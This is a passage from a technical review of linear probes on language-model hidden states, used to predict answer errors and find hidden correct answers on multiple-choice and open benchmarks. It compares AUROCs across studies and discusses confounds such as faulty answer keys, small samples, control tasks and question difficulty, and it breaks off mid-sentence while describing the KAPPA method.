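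The simplest explanation is that the probe picks up much of the same confidence signal that the letter probabilities already show. If so, a score of 0.829 is weak evidence that the model can check its answers. The extra 0.029 is more interesting because it comes from information that the baseline did not capture. Part of this gain only offsets a small loss from combining the five sources, and the gain over the confidence measures alone is 0.023. Even that gain may not reflect knowledge of the correct option.

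Lucky guesses do not fully explain why the probe's AUROC was no higher than 0.829. If all of Qwen's errors were blind guesses among four options, there would be one lucky guess for every three errors, and a detector that identified every guess would reach an AUROC of 0.963. If Qwen had first narrowed each guess to two options, the detector would still reach 0.889. Some of the remaining errors may be answers that Qwen gave as confidently as its correct ones, as the hypothesis predicts. The probe may also have failed to extract information that was present.

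More flexible classifiers did worse than the linear probe on the same hidden states from Qwen. The linear probe reached 0.829, compared with 0.783 for a small neural network and 0.809 for a method based on decision trees. These results don't support the idea that a linear probe misses a signal that a nonlinear one could use. However, the classifiers had fewer than 1,750 questions to learn from, and Li and colleagues gave the neural network only limited training.

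### Facts asked without options

If factual questions were inherently hard for error probes, the probes should also fail on open ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using probes that run before the model answers. They avoided multiple choice so that lucky guesses would not distort the results.

Their probe is especially simple. They average the hidden states for questions the model goes on to answer correctly, giving the vector μ₁, and those for questions it gets wrong, giving μ₀. The probe's direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀, and the score of a new hidden state h is

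score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means that the model will probably answer correctly.

They trained this probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other datasets without retraining. They mainly compared it with a classifier that was also trained on TriviaQA to predict which questions each model got right. The classifier's only input was a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, so it had no access to the hidden states of the model being tested. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

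| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

The results suggest that being factual does not by itself make a question hard for probes. A probe trained on trivia predicted errors about cities with an AUROC of at least 0.84 for five of the six models. It failed on GSM8K, whose word problems take several steps to solve, but did well on sums such as 5 plus 2. The failure is therefore specific to multi-step problems.

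On TriviaQA itself, however, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. Some questions are hard for most models, and their wording often shows this, so a classifier can reach an AUROC of 0.8 on trivia without access to the model's internal state. The evidence that the probe detects something about the model comes from the other datasets, where the text classifier did much worse. Wording was less predictive on CyberMetric, where Li and colleagues got only 0.578 from the question and its options, although they used a cruder summary based on word frequencies.

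This probe runs before the model answers, so it can only estimate whether the model is likely to succeed on the question, not check the answer itself. Its extreme scores are consistent with this. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin. The question about A. A. Milne's birth year also scored high, but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt asked for an answer, and these questions scored lower than the ones the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the probe's direction could also be called a confidence direction.

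A confidence signal can thus predict many errors on open factual questions, but it misses confident errors like the one about Milne.

The medals questions had the lowest scores of the factual sets. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.586, below the text classifier's 0.622. Even probes trained on medals questions often did worse than probes trained and tested on other topics. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to the difficulty of the questions, which require several steps of recall. Another possible reason is that many Olympic events have only a few plausible winning countries, so an informed guess is often right, much as it is on a multiple-choice question.

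Performance was already robust with 160 trivia questions for training, and 2,560 were enough to match the full training set of 48,540. The CyberMetric probes had about 1,400 training questions in each round, so a shortage of data is probably not the main reason for their lower scores. This comparison is rough, because Li and colleagues' probe fits thousands of coefficients to the labels, while the other method only takes the difference between two averages.

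### Probes that fail outside their training topic

The failure on GSM8K could mean that hidden states contain no information about success in mathematics, or that a probe trained on trivia uses the wrong direction to detect it. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and programming tasks. They read the hidden states before the model started its answer and used separate data to choose the layer and token.

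Averaged over GSM8K and two harder mathematics sets, their linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.79 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A classifier based on word frequencies in the question reached 0.64 and 0.68. Hidden states therefore do contain information about success in mathematics, and the trivia probe failed largely because it did not transfer to mathematics. For the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, question length alone predicted success better than the linear probe, with 0.73 against 0.68.

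A similar failure of transfer can make a multiple-choice test look harder for probes than it is. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested error probes on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Probes trained on mathematics problems scored only 0.54 and 0.55, close to guessing, but probes trained on ARC-Challenge did better than chance. The paper attributes this to error signals for different subjects lying along different directions in the hidden states. Someone who tested only the mathematics probes might have wrongly concluded that the model had no usable knowledge about the science questions.

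Orgad and colleagues also tested error probes on datasets the probes had not been trained on. According to Li and colleagues, Orgad's team found that the probes generalised only slightly better than a baseline that used the model's output logits. A fair test of the missing-knowledge hypothesis therefore needs probes trained on the same kind of questions as those in the test set.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that probes get worse when a model reasons for longer. When GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 91.4% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64. The model clearly did not lose knowledge, since it solved more problems. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states still reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information remained in a form that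 a linear probe could not read. Whether the model answered correctly may also have depended more on reasoning that came after the researchers recorded the hidden state.

The same researchers ran a test on competition problems for which they had human students' results. The model's hidden states predicted how hard the problems were for the students (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64).

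An error probe may therefore succeed partly by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this by including question difficulty in the baseline. With that baseline, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to error prediction across different questions, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. The second result is more relevant to verification because question difficulty is the same for both answers.

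### Weak results on exams and the reasons offered for them

Error probes give weak results on some factual exams. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used hidden states to flag doubtful answers on MedQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge. After the 40% of answers that looked least reliable were withheld, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

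For 1,000 questions, those figures mean that the model gave about 668 right answers and 332 wrong ones. The detector withheld 400 answers, leaving about 434 right and 166 wrong. It removed half of the errors, but also 35% of the right answers. If it gave only two scores, "keep" and "withhold", its AUROC would be about 0.575. The model's own statements of confidence also predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.635.

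Researchers have suggested reasons besides a shortage of training examples for poor results on exams like these. Hedström and colleagues used error probes to steer models towards correct answers and found this hard on two subsets of MMLU. They suggested overlap between the answer classes, the complexity of the task and the number of labels as possible causes. They did not list missing knowledge, and they left their suggestions for later work to test.

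An experiment in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) comes closer to testing the role of knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict, given an MMLU question and a response, whether the response was correct. Each model did this for its own responses and the other model's. Qwen predicted correctness better, which the researchers attributed to its greater knowledge of the answers, since it scored 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scored 78.3%.

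They then repeated the experiment without showing the response. A predictor that knows the answer can use it to check a response, but it loses this advantage when the response is hidden. From these and further experiments, they concluded that models have little special information about their own correctness, and that using a stronger model matters more than using the one that produced the answer.

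This supports part of the hypothesis by suggesting that knowing the answer to an MMLU question helps a model judge a response to it. But Qwen and Llama differ in more than their knowledge. The predictors were also whole language models trained to judge text, so they could draw on all the facts in their weights, whereas a probe can use only the information in one hidden state.

There is also evidence that hidden states can hold more information about multiple-choice answers than the output shows. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* describes a probe that estimates the gap between the model's probability for an answer and the ideal value, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method adds this estimate to the original probability and chooses the option with the highest result. Across three 7-billion-parameter models, this raised accuracy by 10% on average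 and halved a standard measure of miscalibration. Without retraining, the probe also raised accuracy by an average of 14% on four other multiple-choice tests, including ARC-Challenge.

Detecting guesses alone cannot raise accuracy, so the probe must have used some information about the correct options. It may only be correcting for the model's biases, such as favouring certain letters, and some of the tests require common sense or calculation more than factual recall. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that error probes fail on multiple choice because the model has no further information.

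### Which scores are comparable

The table lists the main AUROCs. Numbers separated by a slash are in the same order as the models.

| Study | Format and test | Model | Probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Open, invented codes | Qwen2.5-7B / Llama-3.1-8B | 0.944 / 0.915 | 0.989 / 0.971 (inputs and outputs) |
| Li and colleagues | Open, codes split into blocks | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.832 | 0.809 (inputs and outputs) |
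| Li and colleagues | Multiple choice, CyberMetric | Qwen2.5-7B / Llama-3.1-8B | 0.829 / 0.792 | 0.820 / 0.747 (inputs and outputs) |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Open, cities, trained on trivia | Six models | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 (question text) |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Open, medals, trained on trivia | Six models | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 (question text) |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Open, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B / 7B | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.68 (word frequencies) |

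Within each row, the probe and its baseline can be compared directly because both predict the same model's errors on the same questions. But the baselines differ between studies. Li and colleagues' baseline used the answer and the model's confidence in it, while the baselines in the other two studies used only the question. A probe that beats word frequencies by 0.20 may still add almost nothing to the probabilities the model already provides.

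The rows for cities and medals use the same models and the same trained probes, so the difference between them reflects the questions. The scores for CyberMetric and cities can't be compared in this way, because their probes read the hidden state at different points and only Li and colleagues trained theirs on questions from the test used to evaluate it.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the multiple-choice format. A test that did would ask a model the same questions, including the Boardwalk one, with and without options. It would also use the same definition of an error, train a separate probe for each format, and account for lucky guesses.

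## Checks for causes other than missing knowledge

Factors other than lucky guesses can also change an error probe's AUROC while the model's knowledge stays the same. Some make a probe look weak on multiple choice, and others make it look strong on the tests that researchers compare with multiple choice. Most are easier to check than the model's knowledge, so it makes sense to check them first.

### Faulty answer keys

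If the answer key for the Boardwalk question wrongly gave C, a model that correctly chose Oasis would count as wrong. An error probe that gave this answer a low risk score would then be penalized for a correct prediction.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. That figure includes unclear questions, garbled options, and questions with no correct option or more than one, so the share with the wrong answer marked as correct is smaller. Errors are more common in some subjects. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had an error, and nearly a third had the wrong answer marked as correct.

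Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 40 of them with wrong answer keys, and a model answers 850 correctly. If the model is equally accurate whether the key is right or wrong, it correctly answers 34 of the 40 questions with wrong keys, and all 34 answers are counted as errors. Its other 6 answers to those questions are also counted as errors, unless one matches the wrong key. It makes another 144 errors on the remaining 960 questions. The researchers therefore record about 184 errors, of which 34, or 18%, are correct answers.

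A detector that caught every real error would have an AUROC of only 0.908 on these labels, because it could not distinguish the 34 correct answers mislabeled as errors from the model's other correct answers. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.74.

The problem gets worse as models improve. If the model were truly right on 950 questions, 38 of its 88 recorded errors would be correct answers, and the highest possible AUROC would fall to 0.784. A probe could therefore score lower on a model with more knowledge, the opposite of what the missing-knowledge hypothesis predicts.

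Parts of real tests can be this flawed. Gema and colleagues report that the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 57% on all the virology questions but 93% on the sound ones. At those rates, 100 virology questions would produce 43 recorded errors, only about 3 of them on sound questions.

Faulty questions can also make a probe look better than it is. One econometrics question in MMLU refers to an equation that is missing. A model is likely to get such questions wrong, and a probe could learn to predict these errors by detecting missing context, without checking the answers.

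Labels can also be wrong when the answer key is correct. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, many answers to school mathematics problems were marked wrong because a limit of 224 tokens cut them off, and only 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct.

To check for these faults, people can verify the answer key without seeing the model's answers. The researchers can then retrain and retest the probe on the sound questions only. Checking the recorded errors first is efficient. In the first example, 18% of them are correct answers marked wrong because the key is wrong, while only 4% of all questions have a wrong key. Some recorded successes also need checking, because a model may have matched a wrong key. On two MMLU subjects, some models agreed with the key at least as often on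 faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues consider this possible evidence that the models had memorised the test. The language models they tried as checkers, all from 2024, could not replace the experts, because even the most sensitive ones, which found over 80% of the faulty questions, also flagged many sound ones.

### Too few examples for a long vector

A linear probe on a hidden state with 4,096 numbers has 4,097 coefficients to fit. With only a few hundred training examples, the probe can usually reproduce any labels perfectly, even random ones, and the chance patterns it fits add noise to its predictions on new questions.

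A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the hidden states for right answers and for wrong answers each scatter around their own average, with the same spread of 1 in all d directions, and the two averages are a distance Δ apart. A probe estimates both averages from n right and n wrong answers and uses the difference as its direction, like the trivia probe in the previous section. Its AUROC on new questions is then approximately

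AUROC ≈ Φ(Δ² / √(2(Δ² + 2d/n))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the term 2d/n comes from errors in estimating the averages. The table uses Δ = 2 and d = 4,096.

| Wrong answers in training, with as many right ones | AUROC on new questions |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 |

The hidden states contain the same information in every row. A researcher with 100 wrong answers would get a weak probe and might conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

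Real probes usually need fewer training examples than this, because hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have numbers, and because training methods penalise large coefficients. The trivia probes worked well with 160 questions. DRIFT, a probe from Hussain and Kantarcioglu's *PARALLAX* (2026), compares hidden states from four layers and takes 49,164 numbers as input, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.915 on one test set with 400 training examples. A small sample is therefore a possible cause of a weak result, but it isn't enough to explain one by itself.

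A probe needs more examples when an exam mixes subjects, because each subject contributes only a few errors. A sample of 570 MMLU questions might include ten from each subject, and a model with 80% accuracy would get about two of those ten wrong. If each subject has its own error direction, as the ARC-Challenge experiment suggested, two errors are far too few to find it, and the probe can learn little beyond what the subjects share.

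Having few errors also makes the test imprecise. In an early experiment with the looped model, only about 19 of the held-out answers were wrong. Hidden states seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.141, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.290. A repeat with 510 new questions gave an increase of 0.095, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.157.

A learning curve shows whether more data would help. The researchers train the probe on, say, 100, 200, 400 and 800 questions, using several random samples of each size, and test it on the same held-out questions. If the AUROC is still rising at 800, the probe needs more data. If it has levelled off, more questions of the same kind will probably not help, though the model may still contain the information in a form that the probe can't extract.

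The effect of training-set size on a probe's accuracy can differ between tasks. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes for grammar on about 40,000 sentences and then on 4,000 and 400. With less data, probes for parts of speech lost little accuracy, but probes for the grammatical links between words lost a lot.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang were mainly concerned with the opposite problem, a probe that does well because it has learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. Grammatical information doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real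 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Since the network could memorise almost any labels, its slight advantage on real parts of speech is poor evidence that the hidden states contained grammar in a nonlinear form. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on real parts of speech only to 97.2% and raised its selectivity to 16.6 points.

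When a probe has low selectivity, we cannot tell whether it used a shortcut, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for a good score on random labels. Its own probe reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests had suggested it was the most selective of the probes compared. The hidden states probably helped, since they make it easy to recognise a word.

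For an error probe, the equivalent is to give each repeated item a random label of "right" or "wrong". In Li and colleagues' open task, for example, each security code would get one random label, and a good score would show that the probe can recognise the codes. The same method can reveal whether parts of one source item are in both the training and test data, a mistake that inflated results in an earlier paper on the looped model.

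Researchers can also design a control to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. On a multiple-choice exam, shuffling labels within each subject would similarly show how much a probe detects beyond the subject.

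### Test sets that give the answer away

Repeated codes probably inflated Li and colleagues' open score, and other open tests contain shortcuts too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found such a shortcut when they compared 22 methods of detecting false answers on six test sets. They ran all the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and the leading ones on 11 other models.

In four of the test sets, the input contained both a correct and a false answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested whether wording alone could identify the false answers, using a score based on word overlap between the false answer and the reference answer. On HaluEval, a set of open questions, this score reached an AUROC of 0.98 without any access to the model, and DRIFT reached 0.96. When the model generated its own answers instead, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

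The drop is better evidence of a shortcut than the wording score, because the wording score uses the reference answer, which a monitor would not have. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, since other tables in *PARALLAX* give DRIFT scores of 0.91 and 0.64 on HaluEval. But a probe trained on such data could clearly get much of its score from the way the test was written.

Two supervised probes still did well on HaluBench, whose inputs did not contain a pair of answers. DRIFT reached 0.915, and SAPLMA, a simpler probe that reads one layer, reached 0.911. Both averaged 0.879 over the 12 models. Wording may also explain part of their performance, since the word-overlap score was 0.77.

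On RAGTruth, by contrast, DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46, slightly below guessing. RAGTruth's answers come from systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, and an answer counts as false if the documents do not support it. Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the documents contain the facts needed to check the answer. The probes had about 400 training examples, as they did on HaluBench. They may have failed because one unsupported detail in a long response barely shows in the average over all its tokens, which DRIFT uses, or in the last token, which SAPLMA uses.

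Multiple-choice questions also include the correct answer among the options without marking it, so a text classifier can use this only if correct and incorrect options differ in style. On CyberMetric, Li and colleagues' text classifier did only slightly better than guessing, so wording probably did not inflate the probe's score much.

### False statements that the model finds plausible

Many early probes had to reject obviously false statements. Azaria and Mitchell, who introduced SAPLMA in 2023, made each false statement by randomly replacing part of a true one, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, tested whether such probes still work on errors a model might actually make.

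They first repeated the original experiment with Llama 2-7b, training the probe on five topics and testing it on a sixth. They then wrote harder false statements using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. They kept a fact only if the true statement was among the 10% of candidates least unexpected to the model, which they took as a sign that the model knew the fact. For each fact they kept, they chose a false statement that was about equally plausible to the model, such as "Tantalum has the symbol Tm", where the original set had used "Cs".

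Finally, they sampled ten of the model's own answers to each of a set of TriviaQA questions, had GPT-4o mini mark them, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. The model's answers to one question included both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". They trained and tested the probes on these answers, holding out a different source of quiz questions each time.

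| Statements tested | Probe accuracy, layer 16 of Llama 2-7b |
|---|---|
| True statements and random false ones | 0.83 |
| True statements and plausible false ones | 0.74–0.77 |
| The model's own right and wrong answers | 0.59 |

These figures are accuracies, so they are not comparable with AUROCs, but guessing would give about 0.5 in each row. The probes lost accuracy as the errors became more realistic, and did only slightly better than guessing on the model's own answers. Results on two other question sets were similar.

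Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the last row, because the model could produce the correct answer to every question. It remains possible, though, because a model that answers Arthur half the time and Lancelot the other half may associate both with Guinevere without having learned which of them she married. The perplexity filter is not conclusive either, since Servedio and colleagues note that sentences from a model's training data often have perplexity at least as high as new ones. GPT-4o mini may also have marked some answers wrongly.

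The selection also removed question difficulty as a cue. The model got every selected question right about half the time, so the questions were about equally hard for it, and a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising hard ones.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can get a good AUROC just by recognising hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of 500 easy questions right and 50% of 500 hard ones. A probe that flags exactly the hard questions will flag 250 of the 300 wrong answers and leave 450 of the 700 right ones unflagged, for an AUROC of 0.738. If the model instead had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, its accuracy would be the same, but this probe would score 0.5. A probe can therefore look weak on an exam whose questions are similar in difficulty, even if the model holds as much of the relevant knowledge as it does for an exam with a wider range.

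Researchers can remove the effect of question difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question and counting how often the probe assigns the higher risk of error to the wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%, and so would a probe that detects only how hard a question is.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports both kinds of comparison for Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model worked on logic puzzles. The probe read the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. On 1,164 puzzles, a baseline that used only the probabilities of those tokens had an AUROC of 0.530, and hidden states raised this to 0.683.

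Most of that gain disappeared when the baseline also included six facts about each puzzle, such as the length of its proof. The baseline then reached 0.681 without hidden states and 0.734 with them, a gain of 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109) that may have been zero. This baseline was demanding because one of the six facts was which option was correct, information a monitor would not have.

When right and wrong answers to the same puzzle were paired, the probe assigned the wrong answer a higher risk in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe must therefore have detected something besides the puzzle's difficulty. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the same 48 tokens got 75%. The probe's success also came almost entirely from pairs in which the model reached the wrong answer sooner, so it may have detected how quickly the model answered. On school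 mathematics, the probe got 53% of 253 pairs right, which is consistent with chance.

The puzzles supply all the facts needed to solve them, so these results concern reasoning more than recall. The same comparison would also be useful on factual questions. For the Boardwalk question, researchers could sample several answers from the model and compare the risk scores if it gives both B and C. Forcing the model to output B is less reliable, because a probe might give B a higher risk score only because the model assigned that letter a low probability.

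### What a weak probe has to pass

The following conditions should hold before a probe's weak error prediction on a multiple-choice test counts as evidence of missing knowledge. They only rule out other causes, so the hypothesis that knowledge is missing still needs direct evidence about which facts the model has.

- People have verified the answer key, and the AUROC remains low on the sound questions.
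- The AUROC is well below the maximum that lucky guesses allow.
- The learning curve has levelled off, the training questions cover the same subjects as the test, and there are enough wrong answers for a narrow interval.
- The same kind of classifier can read something that the hidden states certainly contain, such as the letter the model chose.
- The probabilities of the option letters do not predict errors better than the probe does. If they do, the probe has missed available information.
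- Any higher score used for comparison, such as one from an open test, holds up against control tasks and a text-only baseline.
- The probe also fails to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, so a narrow range of difficulty is not the cause.

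## Probes that look for the correct answer behind a wrong one

A weak error probe doesn't show whether the model has the fact. An answer probe tests this more directly because it predicts the correct option instead of the risk of error. Researchers train it on one set of questions, apply it to others, and look at the ones the model got wrong. Suppose the model picks C (The Stone Roses) on the Boardwalk question, and the probe, which wasn't trained on that question, picks B (Oasis). The model's hidden state may then have contained information favoring Oasis. The probe could be right by luck in a single case, so researchers need to count such cases over a whole test.

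The count has to include losses. Let r be the share of all questions where the probe is right and the model wrong, and l the share where the model is right and the probe wrong. The probe's accuracy exceeds the model's by r − l. A gain of zero can therefore mean that the two always agree, or that the probe corrects as many answers as it spoils. The agreement rate narrows this down, because r + l cannot exceed the share of questions on which the two choose different options. Hence

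r ≤ (gain + disagreement) / 2.

The test can find information that a model has but does not use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* applied it only to cases where the model output a wrong candidate, on a task where the prompt supplied the correct value. A linear probe on the final layer identified the right candidate in 73.9% of these cases, 37 times the rate of guessing. However, the model did not have to recall anything from its weights, so this result does not measure factual knowledge.

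Early work on factual questions found less evidence of hidden correct answers. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared linear probes with the outputs of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on questions with two possible answers. For GPT-J, the probe was right on 62.5% of general yes-or-no questions and the output on 61.8%. The probe's lead was larger on science questions (88.6% against 84.1%) and on true-or-false claims about well-known entities (71.0% against 50.4%). When Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by confidence, they found that one of the two was unsure in most cases. The probe was often confidently right while the output was confidently wrong only on the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many errors. They concluded that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, not from answers that the models knew but did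 not give.

### Two probes on one hidden state

Park and colleagues ran the test on 11 multiple-choice benchmarks, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They end the prompt with the start of an answer, such as "The correct answer is (", and record the hidden state at its last token, just before the model outputs its choice. They then train two linear classifiers on that state. The knowledge probe is their answer probe, and the prediction probe learns to predict which option the model will choose. For the Boardwalk question, the training label would be B for the knowledge probe and C for the prediction probe.

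To guard against the model's preference for particular labels, the researchers presented each question with its options in several orders. They also tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that spread the model's choices most evenly. They trained both probes at every layer. Among the layers where the prediction probe was at least 85% accurate on validation questions, they chose the one where the knowledge probe did best.

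The table gives results for eight of the benchmarks, with Qwen before the slash and Llama after it. Agreement is the share of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model select the same option. The last column is an upper limit on the share of the model's errors that the probe corrects, calculated by dividing the bound from the inequality above by the model's error rate.

| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | Gain from knowledge probe (points) | Agreement | Errors corrected, at most |
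|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% / 56.7% | +21.3 / +19.6 | 61.8% / 62.1% | 72% / 66% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% / 59.9% | +9.3 / +29.3 | 84.0% / 59.2% | 75% / 87% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% / 32.6% | +2.5 / +4.1 | 60.3% / 53.7% | 40% / 37% |
| MMLU Humanities | 59.9% / 58.6% | +2.6 / +3.4 | 78.5% / 77.9% | 30% / 31% |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 78.8% / 74.0% | +0.2 / −0.6 | 95.9% / 90.5% | 10% / 17% |
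| MMLU STEM | 65.2% / 54.7% | +0.2 / +0.2 | 89.7% / 91.1% | 15% / 10% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% / 85.0% | +0.0 / +0.2 | 98.5% / 98.0% | 8% / 7% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3% / 75.7% | −0.3 / +0.0 | 89.8% / 96.4% | 18% / 7% |

On TruthfulQA, the probe's accuracy is 21.3 points higher than Qwen's, and Qwen errs on 41.2% of questions, so the probe must correct at least 52% of Qwen's errors. On MMLU STEM, it corrects at most 15% of Qwen's errors and 10% of Llama's, and for nearly every error it corrects, it gets wrong a question the model answered correctly. Park and colleagues describe the gap between knowledge and prediction as widespread, but say it is small on benchmarks that mainly test knowledge, which are the ones the missing-knowledge hypothesis is about.

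### Why MMLU STEM fits absent knowledge without proving it

If a model lacks the facts needed for the questions it gets wrong, its hidden states contain no trace of the correct option, and an answer probe can only follow the same clues as the model to the same wrong options. This happened on MMLU STEM, where the probe was trained on the answer key but still repeated the model's choice about nine times in ten. The result is evidence against the model having unused knowledge, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. Too little training data is not an obvious explanation, because the same method produced large gains on TruthfulQA with 2,208 training items, while MMLU STEM supplied 10,040 (both figures count each option order separately).

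Inaccessible knowledge would give the same result, though, because a probe on the original wording misses such a fact just as the model does.

GSM8K shows how much the probe can miss. In the multiple-choice version, where Qwen had to answer immediately, its accuracy was 47.8% and the knowledge probe's was 50.3%. When Qwen could write out its solution, with no options to choose from, it solved 91.6% of the problems. Treating the probe's accuracy as the limit of Qwen's ability would underestimate that ability by about 40 points. Qwen had lacked the chance to work through the computation, and MMLU STEM has a similar problem because its 18 subjects include college mathematics, physics and statistics. On many of its questions, the model may have all the facts it needs but be unable to finish the calculation before it outputs a letter.

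Mixing subjects could also hide a gap. If the model represents "this option is correct" along different directions for physics and anatomy, a single linear probe for all 18 subjects might find neither, just as the error probes trained on mathematics failed on science questions. Park and colleagues found that probes trained on one benchmark usually transferred poorly to others. But they also found gains with their probe on the varied questions of TruthfulQA, which weakens this explanation unless something simpler accounts for those gains.

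### What the large gains may consist of

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. A model that has read the misconception many times tends to repeat it, but it may also have learned the correction. This makes the benchmark a natural place to look for knowledge that a model has but doesn't use.

A classifier can also partly solve TruthfulQA without any factual knowledge. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. *Judging by the Cover* identifies negation as one cue, with 25% of the true answers opening with one, compared with 6% of the false answers. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, adds that a model shown all the options at once may be able to use simple test-taking tricks, such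 as picking the odd one out.

Park and colleagues' knowledge probe could have learned these cues, because it reads a hidden state computed from all four options and is trained on other TruthfulQA questions. Its accuracy was 80.1% for Qwen and 76.3% for Llama, close to what the decision tree could reach, although the comparison is loose because Park and colleagues used three randomly chosen wrong options per question. KAPPA, their correction method, gave stable results when they redrew the wrong options at random, but redrawing would not remove a difference in style between true and false answers. Training a probe with the question hidden would measure how much of the gain depends on such cues.

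The gains on BBQ have a similar weakness. On about half of its questions, the right choice is "undetermined" because the text does not say which person did something. Llama chose this option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe can learn from the answer key that "undetermined" is often right. Learning this corrects a real fault in the model's behaviour, but the probe can do so without finding any fact that the model had failed to use.

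MMLU STEM has fewer rules of this kind. A probe trained on the correct answer to one cell biology question learns little that helps with the next question, so it depends on whatever the model has retrieved. The difference between the benchmarks may therefore reflect both how much unused knowledge the model has and how much a classifier can learn about a test from its answer key.

### Aligning the model's choice with the probe's

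To see whether the model can use the signal that the knowledge probe reads, Park and colleagues edit the hidden state. Let z_know and z_pred be the lists of scores that the knowledge probe and the prediction probe give to the options. For the Boardwalk question, z_know might be highest for B and z_pred highest for C. KAPPA looks for the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the prediction probe's scores equal to the knowledge probe's. The solution is

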